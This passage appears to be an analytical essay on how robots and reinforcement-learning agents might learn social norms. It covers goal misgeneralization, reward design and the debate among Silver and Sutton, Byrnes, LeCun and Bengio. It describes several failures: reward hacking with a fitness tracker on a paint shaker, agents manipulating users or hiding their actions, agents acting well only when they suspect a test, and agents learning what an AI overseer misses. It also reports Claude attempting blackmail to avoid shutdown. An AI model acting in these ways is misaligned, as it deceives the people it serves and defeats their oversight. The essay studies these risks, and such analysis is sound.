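More varied training helps, but the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels made a large difference. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level, and this was enough for the agent to go to the coin even in parts of the level where it had never appeared in training. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to place it at varied positions over a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location.

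More recent experiments by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show that a small share of unusual levels is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. They trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of unusual levels, in which the intended goal and an easier substitute required different behaviour. With standard training, agents in two kinds of maze learned the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels were unusual. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

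Rare exceptions may have little effect on training. Suppose the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the levels, and an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 point in each of those levels. Its average loss across all levels is then at most α. If α is 0.01 and training stops when the agent is within 0.02 points of the best possible average, training can end with the agent still pursuing the wrong goal.

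The alternative is to keep choosing levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is then gets more and more mazes with the cheese somewhere else. All the methods of this kind led the agent to seek the cheese when only 1 per cent of the original levels had it outside that corner, and some worked with fewer.

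These methods have to estimate the best possible result, which is sometimes difficult. In a maze with keys and chests, one method did worse than standard training because it based its estimate on the highest score agents had reached so far, and agents rarely scored well in the unusual levels. The methods also need a correct reward in those levels, which is hard to ensure when the reward comes from people, who may never have shown what they want in such situations.

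Oliveira and colleagues' kitchen game has the same weakness. The Latino group's reward function gave more reward both for an onion on the shared counter and for the other chef having an onion. Leaving an onion on the counter usually achieves both. To find out which mattered more to the participants, the researchers would need rounds in which an onion left on the counter does not get to the other chef, for example because that chef cannot reach the counter. In those rounds, an agent that valued onions on the counter would still leave them there, but one that valued the other chef having onions would have no reason to.

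## What this means for robots and other systems without a language model

An agent that keeps leaving onions where the other chef can't reach them loses a few points in a video game, but a robot that made a similar mistake in a real kitchen might leave a hot pan within a child's reach. How designers could prevent this depends partly on whether the robot has any language, as many robots do in late 2026.

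### Which machines lack language

Many new robot controllers start from a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from images and text together. Le Fil Robotique's *DeepCybo PhysBrain 1.5 obtient un score de 72,5 sur 28 benchmarks* (2026) describes a controller that extends one such model, Qwen3-VL, to produce movements as well. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), the Chinese company Meituan trained another controller on 147 million samples of images and text and 15,060 hours of robot movement. When this controller goes wrong, a person takes over, and the training treats the replaced movement as a bad example and the correction as a good one. Even a robot that has learned from text therefore gets some of its training without words.

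Other robots learn mostly from recordings of people. Le Fil Robotique's *Amap met en open source Lambda-0, un modèle humanoïde corps entier* (2026) reports that Amap, Alibaba's mapping subsidiary, trained a humanoid's controller only on first-person human data. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model that learned from 50,000 hours of first-person video, labelled with hand movements and descriptions in ordinary language.

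Programs that steady a drone, balance a legged robot or play Go usually have no language. Several new companies also plan general-purpose agents that would learn mainly from their own experience or from sensor data. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which builds models of the physical world, raised $1.03 billion in March, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*.

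More and more robots also work among strangers. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026. Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth.

### How a machine comes to give way

A car or a robot can acquire a convention such as keeping its distance in several ways:

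- Engineers write a rule. A car that must stay two seconds behind the one in front keeps 60 metres away at 30 metres per second.
- Engineers write a penalty into the reward function. The agent that beat champion drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo lost reward for collisions, which encouraged it to race fairly.
- The machine imitates recordings of people and picks up their conventions along with their skills.

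To use a rule or a penalty, engineers have to know the convention and express it in code. This is easy for a following distance, but hard for merging into heavy traffic, where a driver has to judge whether another driver is slowing down to let them in. Imitation may work better in such cases, though it can also teach a car to tailgate.

A robot's success at its tasks is little evidence of how considerately it treats people. After further training on a robot, the Open-HumanWAM model succeeded in 92 per cent of trials in tidy scenes, but this does not show whether it would wait for a person to move their hand out of the way. Even when a machine does behave considerately, as when a car gives way, watching it does not reveal how it learned to do so. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a robot on recordings from places with different customs, such as passing people on the left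 or on the right. If the copies then behaved differently in the same corridor, the custom each followed would have come from the people in its recordings.

### Rewards that come from experience

Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents trained to imitate people or please human judges will struggle to discover anything people do not already know. They want agents to learn over months or years from the consequences of their own actions. People would still be part of an agent's experience, as they are part of a dog's. The rewards would come from measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels, and from people's reports of how a cake tastes or how much their head hurts.

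To keep such an agent useful, Silver and Sutton suggest learning at two levels:

1. A user gives the agent a goal, such as improving the user's fitness.
2. A neural network chooses measurements that fit the goal and combines them into a reward function.
3. The agent learns to increase that reward.
4. The user's satisfaction or unhappiness then leads the network to change the combination.

A simple version of the reward function would be

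reward = a × hours of sleep + b × steps taken − c × resting heart rate,

where the network adjusts a, b and c to please the user, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Silver and Sutton argue that this would allow people to correct a bad reward function gradually. An agent making too many paperclips would detect people's concern and change course before it had used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee good behaviour, that people would have fewer opportunities to intervene, and that such agents may be harder to interpret.

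Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, doubts that the plan can work. In his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that the agent could increase the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. If the user walks 8,000 steps a day and the shaker registers 80,000, the agent earns ten times as much reward from steps by using the shaker, for any positive value of b. Setting b to zero removes the agent's reason to cheat, but also its reason to encourage walking.

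The user could complain about the shaker, and the network would then change the reward. But Byrnes argues that an agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction has an incentive to manipulate or coerce the user into expressing it. Developers can switch off today's agents and fix their rewards when something goes wrong. A much more capable agent could foresee this and hide what it was doing. Silver and Sutton's method may therefore work well for a long time and then fail once the agent plans well enough, and they give no way to tell when that point is near.

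### Social drives like those of people

Byrnes also explains why such an agent could watch people all day without coming to care about them. Suppose it sees Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns what Ahmed wants and what queuing leads to, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Hunters likewise work out what their prey wants without caring about the prey. According to Byrnes, most people have an innate drive to fit in, so seeing Ahmed in the queue makes them feel to some extent that queuing is the right thing to do, especially if they like him.

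He thinks language models avoid this problem to some degree. A model that learns to predict what people write also learns to write it, and so inherits many human tendencies without needing a drive to imitate people. But an agent that sees someone else's arm move does not learn from this how to command its own arm.

Robots trained on first-person recordings seem to be an intermediate case. The labels in the Open-HumanWAM data connect what a person saw with how their hands moved, and a robot can learn to reproduce this connection. If people in the recordings usually pass scissors handle first, the robot may do the same without any reward for politeness. This might only be a habit, but it shows that Byrnes's argument applies mainly to agents that learn their behaviour from rewards.

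Byrnes wants those agents to have a reward function that makes empathy and following norms rewarding in themselves, as he thinks the human brain does. He suspects the brain's rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, not only on what happens to them. Copying this would require a way to read the agent's plans as well as its actions.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how these drives work. Byrnes says he has no good plan yet, though he thinks a solution probably exists. Human drives would also be an imperfect model. Byrnes mentions the Europeans who killed or enslaved Native Americans, and most of those Europeans presumably had ordinary social drives. A wish to fit in can make a learner adopt its companions' cruelty as easily as their kindness. Byrnes could reply that social drives at least make real concern for others possible, whereas he does not expect such concern from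 an agent rewarded for heart rates and exam results.

### Objectives that the agent cannot change

LeCun proposes to build the limits into the agent. A statement of his from February 2026, which *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces, calls for systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within safety guardrails. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) set out how such an agent would choose what to do:

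1. It estimates the present state of the world from its sensors.
2. It imagines a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the result.
3. A task objective measures how far the result is from the goal, and a fixed guardrail objective measures how unsafe it is.
4. The agent searches for the sequence that makes these objectives as low as possible.

The agent minimises T + λG, where T is the distance from the goal, G is the danger, and λ is the weight on safety. Suppose a robot meets a frail man in a corridor. Waiting for him to pass gives T = 4 and G = 0, while squeezing past gives T = 1 and G = 2. With a λ of 1, squeezing past scores 3 and waiting scores 4, so the robot squeezes past. It waits only if λ is above 1.5. An absolute ban on passing close to people would remove this trade-off, but the robot might then never get through a busy corridor. LeCun treated guardrails as terms in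 the objective in his 2023 slides, but in his 2026 statement he called them constraints that the system must obey. The two approaches can lead to different behaviour.

Prediction is central to his case for safety. Brown University (2026) quotes him as warning that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might make the agents dangerous. According to The Decoder, he compares guardrails to people's evolved social inhibitions.

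A guardrail against hurting people requires a way to recognise that a person is hurt. In a 2022 paper, LeCun suggests a fixed module that would make an agent enjoy praise and dislike people's pain, alongside drives such as hunger and curiosity. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes considers how engineers might build this module. They could ask people to rate video frames for joy, pain and praise, train a network to predict the ratings, and then freeze the network.

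The frozen network would give a high score to people on a heroin drip who kept thanking the agent. The agent might even find that a film with certain strange textures scored better than any real person. Its search for high scores would lead it to the cases in which the network was wrong. A fixed guardrail that relies on a world model may also stop recognising people if the model keeps learning and changes how it represents them.

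*Steering the future of AI*, from Digital Watch, reports that LeCun answers such worries by comparing AI safety to aircraft safety, which depends on careful engineering and regulation. The comparison is reassuring for machines with a limited job. It is less reassuring for an agent that minimises a cost function, which, unlike an aircraft, may search for actions that its safety systems fail to penalise.

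Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, recommends the opposite approach, a core model with no goals that only makes honest predictions. He thinks systems trained to achieve outcomes can develop hidden objectives and resist shutdown (Fortune, 2026). A model that only predicts could help people check a robot's plans, though a robot that clears tables still needs some objective.

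### What designers would have to decide

#### What to build in

Silver and Sutton, Byrnes and LeCun all expect people's reactions to influence an agent, but something has to make those reactions matter to the agent. In the simulations of norm learning, one general built-in motive was enough, but the worlds were simple and the designers had made it easy for agents to recognise other agents and what they were doing.

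Animals are a less reliable guide to what a machine needs. Laboratory monkeys readily learn to fear snakes but not flowers, which makes it plausible that a robot also needs some preparation but does not show which kind. Monkeys already feel pain and become upset when a companion is alarmed, and a robot may have nothing comparable. Evidence that monkeys learned from their companions to make peace therefore does not show that a robot with the same companions would.

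#### Whose reactions should count

A robot's designers have to decide whether it should learn from its owner, a visitor, a child or a teenager who kicks it for fun, whereas nobody decides who may punish whom in a monkey troop. An agent that learns from everybody equally can pick up a norm that suits nobody, as happened in the simulated groups that grew mostly blue berries.

A robot that learns only from its user may also neglect harm to other people. Suppose a delivery robot saves its customer some time, a benefit of 1 unit, by forcing ten pedestrians to step aside, which harms each of them by 0.2 units. The robot does 1 unit of net harm, but the customer is pleased. Under Silver and Sutton's scheme, the pedestrians' annoyance would matter only if the user cared about it or the designers gave pedestrians a say. How much of a say they should have is a political question, and researchers cannot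 answer it by studying animals or infants.

#### How much variety to provide

The CoinRun agent shows that a machine can easily learn the wrong goal when its training is too uniform. Robots also have trouble when their surroundings change. The Open-HumanWAM model's success rate fell from 92 per cent in tidy scenes to 69 per cent in randomised ones, so it failed almost four times as often.

More recordings help with common situations but can still miss rare ones. If people need a convention once every 50,000 hours on average, there is about a 37 per cent chance that it never appears in 50,000 hours of video. Designers therefore have to stage or simulate rare situations. They also need to vary the teachers, so that the robot learns when to stop following a teacher.

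#### How to test what it has learned

Suppose a robot has learned from people to wait at doorways. Researchers could test whether it also waits at a lift or a narrow gap between shelves, with none of its teachers present and no feedback. They could then make waiting drain its battery or delay a task that earns reward, and record how much drain or delay makes it stop waiting. The robot would need some experience of these consequences before that test.

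Machines are easier to test than animals in some respects. Researchers can copy a robot's controller and give each copy a different history, which they cannot do with a monkey. But if Byrnes is right, a very capable agent might behave well because it suspects that it is being tested, which an animal is unlikely to do. Passing the test would then be weaker evidence about the agent than about the monkey, so researchers would also want to examine the agent's internal workings.

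### What words add

Words are especially useful for teaching a robot about situations that are too rare or dangerous to demonstrate. A person can tell a robot, "Never go into the bedroom, unless there is smoke." To teach that exception by demonstration, somebody would have to fill a bedroom with smoke, and the robot might still learn that it may enter whenever the light is dim.

Language also makes corrections more precise. "Keep drinks away from the laptop" specifies what matters, whereas a push on the robot's arm can be ambiguous. A person can also ask the robot why it stopped instead of inspecting its program, or ask what it would do if a child ran into the room instead of creating the situation.

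*Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton's account leaves out learning from others through language, one of the main ways people learn. Their agents could still take goals from users in words. But Silver and Sutton expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, which would make it harder for people to check an agent's reasoning.

A system that can state a norm may still not act on it. In some test scenarios, according to Fortune, Anthropic's model Claude attempted to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to prevent its own shutdown. Claude can readily explain why blackmail is wrong. Byrnes gives the human example of psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths to care about others and accidentally made them better at faking empathy. The deaf homesigners in Nicaragua suggest that it is also possible to act on norms without being able to state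 them, since they got on well with other people without a conventional language in which to discuss norms.

Language is therefore more useful for instructing a machine than for proving it has the right values. A robot's answers can still reveal honest misunderstandings. For example, if a kitchen robot says its job is to put onions on the counter, its owner can explain that the onions are for the other cook.

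### Three ways to manage without full understanding

Designers of a machine without language could add a language model, restrict it to a narrow task, or rely on non-verbal learning. These options differ in what people can teach the machine and how it is likely to fail.

| | Add a language model | Narrow task with fixed limits | Non-verbal learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people teach a rare exception? | Yes, in a sentence | Engineers can, if they foresee it | Only by staging or simulating it |
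| Can the machine learn local customs? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can people find out why it acted? | They can ask, but the answer may be wrong | Engineers can check the limits | Only through experiments or by studying its internal workings |
| Typical failure | The controller does not do what the language model intended | The machine meets a situation its limits do not cover | The machine learns the wrong lesson |

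A language model could turn a person's instructions into goals for the controller. It would give the robot a description of what people want, but the controller would still need to recognise a laptop or a frightened child and respond correctly.

A language model could also oversee the robot and block bad actions. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 break a norm. An overseer that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the good actions would stop 9 bad actions and about 100 good ones. The owner would see roughly 11 false alarms for every real one and might switch the overseer off.

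In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that using AI to supervise AI is unlikely to help with the reinforcement-learning agents he expects in the future. The risk that supervision fails is greatest if the agent also trains on the overseer's verdicts, since it can then learn which bad actions the overseer misses. Designers could reduce this risk by letting the overseer block actions but not using its verdicts as rewards, though the agent would then learn less from its mistakes.

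Fixed limits have worked better in narrow tasks. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says that automatic emergency braking has cut frontal collisions by 40 per cent. The system only has to detect an obstacle and brake, without caring about pedestrians or knowing any customs, and engineers can test it thousands of times. A household robot does too many different things for its designers to foresee every danger, but they can still limit its speed, its strength and the rooms it may enter.

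Non-verbal learning is most useful for conventions that are hard to write down, such as how close to stand to somebody or when to let them go first. Mistakes in these usually do little harm, and people react to them at once, so the robot gets plenty of feedback. Non-verbal learning is a poor way to teach a robot what to do in a fire. A robot for a home or a hospital should therefore learn manners from the people around it, be told about exceptions and corrections in words, and have limits on force and speed that neither kind of teaching can change.
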